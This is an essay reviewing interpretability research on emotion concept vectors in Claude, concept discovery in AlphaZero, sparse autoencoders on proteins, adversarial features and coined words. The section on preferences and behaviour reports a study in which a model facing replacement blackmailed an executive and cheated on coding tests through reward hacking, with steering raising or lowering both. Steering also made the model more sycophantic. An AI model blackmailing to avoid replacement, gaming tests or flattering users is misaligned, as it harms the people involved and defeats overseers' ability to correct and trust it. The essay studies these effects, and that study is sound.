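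Another test changed a single digit in a user's message. The user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher, dangerous dose. The user is cheerful in both versions, so their mood doesn't explain the difference. But "danger" would fit this result as well as "terror" does. Testing the vector on a story about someone terrified of a harmless balloon could help show which label fits better.

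The vectors also handled negation correctly, unlike some of the truth probes. In early layers, the "happy" vector activated similarly whether a user felt happy or did not. By the late layers, its activation for the negated version had fallen almost to zero.

The vectors form a pattern familiar from psychology. They differ most along a direction that corresponds to valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. For the 45 emotions that people had also rated in a study, position along this direction correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 for two small open models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models organise emotions by valence and by arousal, or intensity.

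Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this pattern surprising and expect simple word embeddings to show something similar. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a correlation of 0.72 in a model without assistant training. The arrangement of the vectors is therefore good evidence that models learn how emotion concepts relate to one another, probably from human writing, but it is not evidence that an assistant has emotions.

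Hollowell's results also show why it helps to know how researchers obtained a vector. At least 52 percent of the vectors were most active on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. Anyone who labelled these vectors by the tokens that activated them most, as many automated methods do, might have concluded that the vectors had nothing to do with emotion.

### Emotion without emotion words

A vector named "grief" might detect only words such as "devastated". Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, argues that earlier studies could not rule this out because their texts contained explicit emotion words. This criticism does not apply to the stories used by Sofroniew and colleagues, but Keeman tested for the problem more directly and in other models.

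He wrote 96 vignettes for eight emotions, leaving out emotion words and descriptions of anyone's inner state. One about grief describes a table set for two, an untouched plate, cold coffee, and a photograph beside a small urn. Each emotion appeared in three kinds of situation, so that a probe could not identify an emotion by recognising a single topic. Another 96 texts covered the same topics without emotional content.

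In all six models tested, probes separated the emotional from the neutral texts perfectly (AUROC 1.000). They were slightly worse at identifying which of the eight emotions a text conveyed when it contained no emotion words. AUROC fell by 4.6 to 6.7 percent in the models with about a billion parameters, and by 1.1 to 1.9 percent in those with eight or nine billion.

Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model as it processed the vignettes. This made the model better at identifying the vignette's own emotion, whichever emotion the source text had. If the activations had represented a specific emotion, they should have pushed the model's answer towards that emotion instead. "Emotionally significant" is thus a better name than "grief" or "anger" for what the transfer carried over.

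These results are strong evidence that models detect more than emotion words. But a person can recognise grief in Keeman's vignette without grieving, so the tests support the term "representation of grief" rather than "grief".

### Effects on preferences and behaviour

To test whether the vectors affect what Claude chooses, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked Claude which it would prefer from every possible pair, presented in both orders. They summarised the answers with Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players from their results against each other. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

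The more active the "blissful" vector was on an activity's description, the higher the activity's preference score tended to be (r = 0.71). The "hostile" vector showed the opposite relationship (r = −0.74). The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations on the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had been preferred half the time would then be preferred about 77 percent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 percent with "hostile" added. Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference closely predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85).

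This shows that the vectors can affect stated preferences, but there are at least two explanations. Steering might put the model into a state resembling bliss, or it might make the description read as if the activity were blissful. The second seems at least as likely, because the steering changed only the activations on the words that described the activity. It was also ten times as strong as the steering that changed behaviour in the next experiment.

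That experiment used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The model played a company's email assistant and learned that another AI system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him 22 percent of the time.

A second experiment measured reward hacking, which here means passing a programming test with a trick instead of solving the problem. It used seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The table shows the effect of steering in both experiments. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector was 5 percent as long as a typical activation vector.

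| Steering | Blackmail (strength 0.05) | Reward hacking (strength 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | About 70% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | About 5% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | About 10% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | About 65% |

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effects did not depend only on whether the emotion was pleasant. Moderate steering towards "angry" made blackmail more common, but at high strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model's written reasoning then showed few moral reservations.

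In one coding example, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat with no sign of emotion in its text. Steering away from "calm" led it to cheat in a similar way, but with outbursts in capital letters. The first case is more informative for naming, because a vector that affected only tone would not have changed the solution.

Steering towards positive emotions also caused problems. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic. For example, when a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely disagreed, but the model steered towards "loving" encouraged the belief. Steering away from these vectors reduced sycophancy but made the replies harsher.

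### Emotions, or concepts of emotions?

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", produced through abstract representations of emotion concepts. They state that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience.

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next stretch of text. To find something more stable, they trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or did not mention their emotions. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned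 peculiarities of the training dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form that such a probe cannot detect.

They also found no vectors specific to the assistant. The model uses one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. It uses the same two sets whether the speakers are a user and an assistant or "Person 1" and "Person 2". An active "afraid" vector is therefore not enough to conclude that the assistant is afraid, even in the functional sense.

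In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) conclude that the study found representations of emotion concepts, not functional emotions. They do not think a system needs a body, facial expressions or conscious feeling to have emotions. It does need to show evidence of what they consider the two core functions of emotion, which are interpreting situations according to context and reorganising processing in response. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee, and these changes last for some time.

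They accept that Claude partly fulfils the first function but object that its vectors are too consistent. Brain studies have found that the same emotion involves different patterns of activity in different people and situations, so they think a uniform fear vector looks more like the meaning of a word. This objection seems weak. Averaging the activations for 1,200 stories will produce one vector per emotion whether or not the individual cases are alike. Neuroscientists also still disagree about how emotion categories map onto the brain, and if they did find a consistent pattern for fear, nobody would conclude that people are never afraid.

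The second function is a more serious problem. Goldenberg and Gross point out that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, and say that Claude's representations do not narrow attention, speed up decisions or shift motivation. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure attention or speed, so it is unknown whether the vectors affect either. A transformer's attention depends on the content of its activations, and a model can write more or less reasoning before it decides, which might correspond to decision speed. The blackmail experiment does show a change in how likely certain responses are, which is one of the effects Goldenberg and Gross ask for. But the researchers steered the model throughout, so the experiment cannot show that the effect would have lasted without steering.

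Goldenberg and Gross say they would change their minds if emotion-like representations produced sustained changes across several aspects of processing. A researcher could test this by steering a model with "afraid" while it reads one paragraph of a long report, then turning the steering off. If, several pages later, the model still attended more to threats and made more cautious decisions, that would support calling the state fear in their sense.

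Sofroniew and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They suggest that continuous activity may be the wrong requirement for a language model, because it can look back at earlier text at any point. That is a reasonable reply to someone who demands a constantly active vector, but it doesn't fully answer Goldenberg and Gross, who ask for lasting effects. Looking back at earlier text could also produce those effects.

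One could also object that the assistant is only a character and its emotions are role-play. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the model does its work by playing this character, so whatever shapes the character also shapes the work. This is a good reason to take the vectors seriously as a safety concern, but it leaves open whether they are emotions, since an author's idea of a character's despair also shapes what the character does.

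Zare (2026) similarly argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a model that learns to predict human text may learn how fear, anger and shame relate to one another, and that steering can work simply because the model uses those concepts for prediction. To show that the model itself has such states, Zare says, researchers would need to find structure that follows the model's own operating history and circumstances, and that human emotion concepts in the training data do not fully explain. The "desperate" vector becomes active when Claude's code fails a test or when Claude notices how much of its token budget it has used. These examples do not meet Zare's standard, because human writing contains many characters who keep failing or run out of time.

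### Would new words fit better?

Goldenberg and Gross think the word "emotion" implies too much. Another objection is that human emotion words obscure functions that only an AI system has. On this view, "desperate" in the coding experiment refers to the pursuit of a goal under tight constraints. The steered model calmly found a trick that passed the tests, while desperate people tend to panic and make mistakes. One proposed replacement is "protenus", a Latin word for moving forward, which few readers would associate with human feelings.

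The evidence for a separate function is limited. The same vector promotes the tokens "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", and steering with it in the blackmail scenario made the model's reasoning increasingly frantic. People under pressure also cut corners, sometimes without showing distress.

A new label would need to make different predictions from the old one. Suppose Claude has to write a poem under a dozen strict rules that it can easily satisfy. The vector should be active if it represents "pursuing a goal under tight constraints", but not if it represents "desperate". If it were active, the new label would fit better, but it would still be in ordinary English.

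Some vectors may need a broader name. The "surprised" vector became very active when a user asked about an attached contract and Claude found no attachment. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this vector may respond to violated assumptions in general. "Violated expectation" would then be a more cautious label, since it does not imply a reaction.

### Is "functional" a real qualification?

In philosophy, a functional emotion would usually be a state with the same causes and effects as an emotion, whether or not it involves feeling. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that anyone who uses the term this way has to say which causes and effects those are. This is difficult because philosophers and scientists disagree about them even for humans, and because some may be specific to humans rather than essential to emotion.

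Williams asks whether three studies, including the one by Sofroniew and colleagues, found functional valence, meaning states that play the role of pleasant and unpleasant feelings. He argues that their methods do not adequately separate such states from preferences, value judgements, attributions of feelings to someone, or role-play. In another of the studies, Ren and colleagues gave models two transcripts formatted to look like their own past conversations and asked which "experience" had made them happier. A model could answer by judging which conversation went better, without having been in a pleasant state during either. The steering experiment with activities is similarly ambiguous.

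Sofroniew and colleagues' definition is less strict than the philosophical one. The table lists what each use of the term adds to the plainer label "emotion concept vector". The stricter sense combines the requirements set by Goldenberg and Gross with those set by Zare.

| Prediction | Terms that imply it | Evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The vector is active on text about the emotion, whoever has it | All three | Found |
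| Steering changes decisions, even when the text shows no emotion | "Functional emotion" in either sense | Found in a coding task |
| The changes resemble those in people who have the emotion | "Functional emotion" in either sense | Mostly found |
| The effects outlast their cause | The stricter sense | No lasting state found |
| Attention and the speed of decisions change | The stricter sense | Not measured |
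| The state follows the model's own condition in ways that human writing does not explain | The stricter sense | Not shown |

As Sofroniew and colleagues define it, "functional" is a substantive qualification because it adds the second and third predictions, either of which could have failed. A vector for hunger extracted in the same way would presumably pass the first test, but there would be no reason to speak of functional hunger unless the vector also made the model act like a hungry person.

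The word "functional" becomes a hedge when people use it without saying which predictions they mean. Sofroniew and colleagues apply "functional emotions" to patterns of behaviour, with the vectors as part of the mechanism. But in a public speech quoted by Williams, Chris Olah, one of the study's authors, said that his team finds "internal states that functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". Here "functionally" describes the internal states themselves, and a listener could easily take this to mean that a state of grief affects the model in all the ways that grief affects a person, which the study does not show.

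It seems best to call the directions "emotion concept vectors", to keep "functional emotion" for the behaviour, and to say which effects researchers have tested when using the second term. For the "desperate" vector, for example, those effects would be more frequent blackmail and reward hacking.

### A label that comes with a checklist

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Anthropic, uses a psychological term that is easier to test. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of conscious access, according to which the brain makes a small part of its activity widely available for report, deliberate reasoning and flexible use, while the rest stays automatic. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic explains that this activity is special in people because they can describe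 it, control it and reason with it.

The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how an activation would affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. They use it to identify the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, and they call these concepts collectively the J-space. According to a summary, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers tested the J-space for five properties of a global workspace and reported that it has all five.

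Readers would have evidence against calling the J-space a workspace if it lacked one of the listed properties, or if the model's automatic processing depended on the J-space as much as deliberate reasoning did. "Functional emotion" has no agreed list of properties, although Goldenberg and Gross and Williams have begun to supply one.

But the five properties are not equally strong evidence. The lens selects concepts by their effect on what the model will say, so it is not surprising that the model can report them. Control and use in reasoning are better tests, because selecting concepts this way does not guarantee either property.

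The list also came from a theory that other people had developed. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, examined the claim before publication and exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the paper's authors. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the report changed partly in response. The word "conscious" in their title adds a further claim. Even if a model had every property on the list, and so deserved the name "global workspace", that would not settle whether it has any experience.

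## How are concepts without a human name found and checked?

Researchers found the emotion vectors by starting from a list of words. To find a concept that nobody has named, they have to start from something else, such as a system's choices or its activations. They then have to show that what they found is neither noise nor something people already have a word for. One of the most thorough attempts concerns AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing a human game.

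### Known chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, first looked for concepts that already had names. They took some from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and programmed 116 others, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained probes for each concept at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. The probes recovered many concepts at least in part. Accuracy typically stayed low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps, after which it rose with depth through roughly the first ten layers.

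The later layers were harder to describe. Probe accuracy stopped rising there and sometimes fell. When the researchers split the activations into components without using labels, they could not explain most of the components in those layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different chess network. Human concepts such as knight outposts could be read with up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones.

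Neither result shows that the later layers contain new concepts. A linear probe can also fail because the network stores a known concept in another form or has discarded it after use.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero's choices

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's plans instead. The study first circulated as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves, so its search supplies pairs of lines of play, one that it prefers and one that it rates lower. The researchers assumed that some concept explains the preference and corresponds to a direction in the activations. They looked for the vector v with the smallest value of

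|v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

such that, at every step t,

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

where zₜ⁺ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is the same for the inferior line. Keeping the sum small drives most entries of v to zero, which should leave out irrelevant information. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so the computation also needs a minimum margin.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also compared each preferred line with several inferior ones that branch off at different moves, so that fewer vectors would fit by accident.

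To find positions that call for advanced ideas, researchers selected ones where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. A player with that advantage can expect to score about 61 percent of the available points.

Many of the resulting vectors represented known ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The teachability filter worked as follows:

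1. Find "prototypes", which are positions where the vector satisfies the inequalities.
2. Choose an earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of them. This is the student.
3. Train the student to imitate the final version's moves on some of the prototypes.
4. Test it on the others, and compare it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

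This removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. The novelty filter then compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The researchers ran both sets of games through the network and derived a set of basic directions from each. They tried to rebuild v from k directions of each set and computed

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept v only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

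Both filters are useful, but they are weaker than their names suggest. Even on random positions, students trained on prototypes improved more than students trained on random positions, so part of their gain came from general chess instruction rather than from one concept. The novelty score requires only that human games represent the vector worse than AlphaZero's games do, even if they represent it well. Because the vectors came from AlphaZero's games, those games may have an advantage. An idea could also be rare in grandmaster games because grandmasters know it but seldom choose to play it.

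### Testing four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, different for each player, without names or descriptions. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

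| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The published table gives a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, but the scores imply 9.)

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports this gain as statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12, but the counts for the 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. A sign test, which uses only whether each score rose or fell, gives a p-value of about 0.11. The evidence that the players improved is therefore only suggestive.

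Four players can be enough to show that something is possible, and Schut and colleagues call their result a proof of concept. The larger problem is that the study had no control group. They acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. A fairer test would have included final puzzles from concepts each player had not studied. If the players improved equally on those, they had learned something about AlphaZero's style but not a particular concept. The result for the student networks suggests that this could have happened.

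One puzzle shows why the concepts are hard to name. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero retreated the bishop to the same square, but only after using it to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king. Later in the line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that works only because of that pawn move. Provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens are both familiar ideas, but a grandmaster described a plan from another puzzle for the same concept as "not natural".

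Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what the puzzles for this concept have in common. They linked its vector to known concepts such as space (control of territory on the board) but did not propose a name. That seems right, since a name would be of little use until someone could tell which new positions it applies to. For now, the vector and its puzzles identify the concept well enough.

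### Discovery with sparse autoencoders

Most networks don't search through plans, so researchers cannot directly apply the method used on AlphaZero, but a sparse autoencoder needs only a network's activations. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts, but accept that simpler methods do better when the concept is known in advance. In one evaluation of 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, probes did no better with autoencoder latents than with ordinary activations. In another evaluation, prompting and fine-tuning were both better than latents at making a model mention a given concept.

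But a probe cannot suggest what to look for. The main positive example in Peng and colleagues is a method that several of them had developed earlier for generating hypotheses about text:

1. Train an autoencoder on embeddings of texts, such as news headlines.
2. Select the latents that best predict an outcome, such as how much readers engage with a headline.
3. Have a language model label each selected latent. The label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers.

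This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the tested alternatives, including topic models and prompting a language model directly, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Researchers can check each hypothesis against data, so they can catch a latent that fires unreliably before it does much harm. When the task is to detect a known concept, an unreliable latent directly lowers accuracy.

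These results support the claim that autoencoders find patterns nobody thought to look for. They are much weaker evidence that autoencoders find concepts without names, because Peng and colleagues define concepts by their descriptions in natural language. "Protests" was unknown only in the sense that nobody had listed it as a possible influence on engagement. If English had no good phrase for a latent, step 3 would still return a label, and the hypothesis might fail even though the latent predicted the outcome. It would be useful to report such cases instead of discarding them, because a latent that predicts an outcome well when every proposed label predicts it badly is a good candidate for a concept without a short description.

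Researchers also have to allow for how many latents they test. With 16,384 latents and a 5 percent significance level, about 820 would pass by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) pairs discovery with formal tests designed for large numbers of concepts, and uses an autoencoder trained on a separate collection of texts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for variables researchers already know about. A latent then has to predict something beyond those variables, so it is less likely to be a familiar influence under another description.

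### Protein features with no database entry

Biology allows stricter checks because databases list thousands of categories and biologists can look for evidence outside the network. A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences. Researchers often label its latents by comparing where they activate with the annotations in Swiss-Prot, a protein database.

Many database categories have no matching latent. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) checked whether each of 476 Swiss-Prot concepts had a latent that matched it with an F1 score above 0.5. Autoencoders for a model with 3 billion parameters matched 233 concepts, while those for a model with 8 million matched 72 or 95. The larger model probably represents more of the concepts, so a concept can lack a match because of the model rather than the vocabulary.

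In the reverse case, a latent fires where the database has no entry, which could be an error, a gap in the database or a new category. In one of several examples from *InterPLM* (2024), latent 939 fires on a single amino acid within a Nudix motif, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated the latent were annotated with this motif. In the exception, the sequence around the amino acid closely resembled the annotated motifs, and a second database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for the protein, so the first database was missing an annotation.

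The label for latent 9046 is less certain. It describes enzymes that use a compound called UDP, but most of the proteins that activate the latent have no annotated binding sites. The researchers used one annotated protein to suggest where UDP and magnesium might bind in the others, and said these suggestions still needed validation.

In both cases the category already existed and only the entry for a particular protein was missing. If a latent represented a new category, the proteins that activate it would probably share no relevant annotation in any database, but they would share something that biologists can measure without the network, such as a similar shape or a similar loss of function when biologists change the amino acids on which the latent fires. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) takes a step toward finding such properties by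 examining whether latents correspond to the local geometry of a protein.

The labelling rule also determines whether researchers could notice a new category. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 latents of a protein model with 6 billion parameters, so having a description is no evidence that a latent fits an established category. *RumiFold* (2026) labels a latent only if it predicts a known concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size does. This rule counts missing annotations as errors, so some good labels may score too low, and the researchers did not test the latents' effects. Still, the unlabelled latents are a sensible place to look for new categories, even if many turn out to be noise.

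Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, who introduced the genome model Evo 2 in 2025, found a latent in it that fires on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The latent also fires on CRISPR spacers, short sequences that bacteria copy from viruses and use to recognise those viruses later. "Prophage" is therefore too narrow a name, but "DNA derived from viruses" covers both without a new word.

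### Compound names

Researchers can often describe an unfamiliar category by combining familiar terms. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), Schubert, Voss and colleagues examined a family of units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each unit responds when one side of the area it covers contains fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred. This probably helps the network find the edges of objects, because the background of a photograph is often out of focus.

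The name describes only what activates the units. "Boundary detector" would be shorter, but it describes a presumed purpose and would also apply to units that respond to changes in colour or brightness. The compound name is also specific enough for others to test whether units elsewhere fit it. Schubert and colleagues found similar units in other image networks, and in 2023 neuroscientists reported neurons in the visual cortex of mice that respond to boundaries between areas of fine and coarse detail. Finding the same category in an animal's brain is better evidence that it is worth naming than a high score within one network.

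### Patterns that people cannot see

A compound name is possible only if somebody can perceive the pattern or measure it in some other way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues studied image patterns that people cannot see. An adversarial example is an image with changes that are too small for people to notice but make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these changes exploit patterns that help to predict the correct answer in ordinary images, whereas many researchers had regarded the errors as a malfunction.

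For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over images x. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after the worst permitted small change δ to each image:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition.

To show that such features exist, the researchers altered photographs imperceptibly until a classifier gave a chosen wrong answer, then used that answer as the label. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", so the whole dataset would look mislabelled to a person. They trained a new network on it and tested the network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. The network was right 63 percent of the time when they had chosen the wrong answers at random. In a second version, they gave every photograph in a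 class the same wrong label, so that the visible features pointed to the wrong answer. The network was still right 44 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance.

The experiment resembles the teachability test for AlphaZero's concepts, except that the student had to be another network. It is good evidence that the patterns are not just noise in one classifier. However, the result does not hold for every adversarial change. In a published response, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful about ordinary images.

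The philosopher Cameron Buckner asks in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) whether such features are real properties that people cannot perceive or artefacts of how networks process images. A feature that helps with prediction could be either, because artefacts can be informative too. For example, the pitch of a siren drops as an ambulance passes because of the relative motion of siren and listener, not because the siren itself changes. Someone who understands this can still use the drop to calculate the ambulance's speed.

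The training and test photographs in the CIFAR-10 experiment came from the same collection, so the patterns might depend on how people gathered or processed them. Testing the network on photographs taken with different cameras and compressed in different ways would help show whether the patterns are features of cats and dogs or of the collection. "Non-robust feature" is a useful term for the whole class of patterns, but there is little reason yet to name an individual one, because nobody could recognise another instance of it without the network.

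### What a claim of novelty must rule out

The simplest alternative explanation for an apparent new concept is noise. A candidate should reappear in new data and in a retrained autoencoder, and it should do better than candidates from an untrained or random dictionary. Retraining AlphaZero itself would also help. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times and compared its replies in a well-known opening where experts consider two moves about equally good. Two runs gave one of the moves a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave it less than 8 percent. A concept from a single run could likewise be an accident of training.

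A candidate can also be a mixture of known concepts, as the latent for Einstein was. To test for this, a researcher could rebuild the candidate's direction as closely as possible from the directions of known concepts, then check whether the part left over still predicts what the network does. Schut and colleagues linked their vectors to known concepts, but these links do not measure how much of a vector those concepts account for. Even if known concepts account for all of a candidate, the combination may deserve its own name. Chess players could describe an attack on two pieces at once without the word "fork", but such attacks are common and useful enough to justify the word.

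Finally, the researcher may not know the existing term. A computer scientist might think that the unit for vertical rails represents a category with no name, while an architect might suggest "balusters". Schut and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing chess, where people have studied and recorded ideas for centuries, and by consulting some of the players most likely to know them. The grandmasters' description of moves as "something new" was better evidence than the novelty score alone. But they were commenting on particular moves, and nobody asked them whether chess already had a word for what the puzzles had in common.

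Few fields are as well documented as chess, and no search of the literature is complete. A claim such as "no match in Swiss-Prot or InterPro" is therefore better than "unknown to biology", because readers can see which databases the researchers checked.

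## Can a newly coined word be given a usable meaning?

AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts still have no names, so players can refer to them only by showing each other puzzles. A coined word would be more convenient if people could learn what it means. Researchers have taught language models new words that reliably change the models' answers. There is much less evidence that people can use such words to understand a model, or that the words correspond to particular features inside it.

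### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. They hold that some concepts belong only to machines and some only to people, and they expect that even concepts that seem shared would differ on close inspection. They conclude that researchers need new words, both for machine concepts that people have to learn and for human concepts that machines have to learn.

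Hewitt and colleagues argue partly from confirmation bias. Researchers hope to find humanlike concepts in networks, and a familiar name makes them more likely to think they have succeeded. Hewitt and colleagues would therefore call the sentiment neuron's concept "sentimentₘ", with m for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet. This is a sensible precaution, but the subscript doesn't indicate what the differences are. Once somebody has found a difference, a qualified name such as "local sentiment in product reviews" is more informative. The paper's experiments don't test whether readers draw fewer wrong conclusions from a new label.

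A good word also has an intermediate level of abstraction. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues see similar extremes in AI research, where a complete account of every computation in a network is too detailed to use, and tests of its outputs alone reveal too little. A good word must also name something the learner is nearly able to grasp already, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

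Finally, people can combine a new word with the words they already have, as English speakers did when they made "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house".

### Objections to the argument

Larger models already share many more human concepts than earlier ones did, so some people expect the problem to disappear. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples will probably persist and that superhuman systems are likely to widen the gap between human and machine concepts. This is a good reason to doubt that all differences will vanish, but it is weaker evidence that there will be many new concepts to name. A chess program, for example, could beat everyone by applying familiar concepts more accurately and looking further ahead.

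A more serious objection is that existing words are enough if we combine them into longer phrases. The authors concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in ordinary language, but reply that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, as anyone who had to manage without the word "house" would find. That is a good reason to coin a word for a concept that people mention often, but it does not support the title's claim that we "can't understand" AI without one.

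Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) provide some evidence in *Skill Neologisms* that a single word can help a model more than a description does. They gave open models three examples of a logical operation on binary digits and asked them to continue. For XOR, which returns 1 if two digits differ, adding the word "XOR" improved accuracy substantially more than adding a description of the rule. For the opposite operation, XNOR, neither the word nor the description helped. "XOR" is about 15 times as common as "XNOR" in recent text, so the models had presumably learned much more about how people use it. A model would have learned even less about a newly coined word than about "XNOR" until somebody trained it on the new word.

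Others would prefer a complete map of a model's features and circuits, with the function of each. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for large models, and note that a full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* has not been enough to understand the worm. The comparison is imperfect, because a wiring diagram does not include what each neuron does. But someone would have to describe each function in the map, which would require even more names.

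A related view is that researchers should aim for exact mechanisms and avoid abstraction altogether. The authors ask which level would count as exact, since a network can be described by its layers, its individual units, the silicon it runs on or the atoms in that silicon. This reply succeeds, but it defends abstraction in general, which includes existing words as well as new ones.

### Teaching a model a new word

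The method that Hewitt and colleagues propose, neologism learning, has three steps:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary, with its own embedding, which can start as a copy of an existing word's.
2. Put the new word into otherwise ordinary prompts, and pair each prompt x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻.
3. Adjust the embedding so that the preferred responses become more likely, and leave every other number in the model unchanged.

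To write the objective, let p be the model with the current embedding and p₀ the model before training. For any response y, let

g(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

which measures how much more likely training has made that response. Later experiments, including those that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, describe, look for the embedding with the smallest average value of

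−log σ(β[g(y⁺) − g(y⁻)]) − log σ(β·g(y⁺))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and β is a constant. The first term gets smaller as the preferred response gains on the rejected one. With this term alone, training could succeed by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one fell further. The second term prevents this by rewarding an increase in the preferred response itself.

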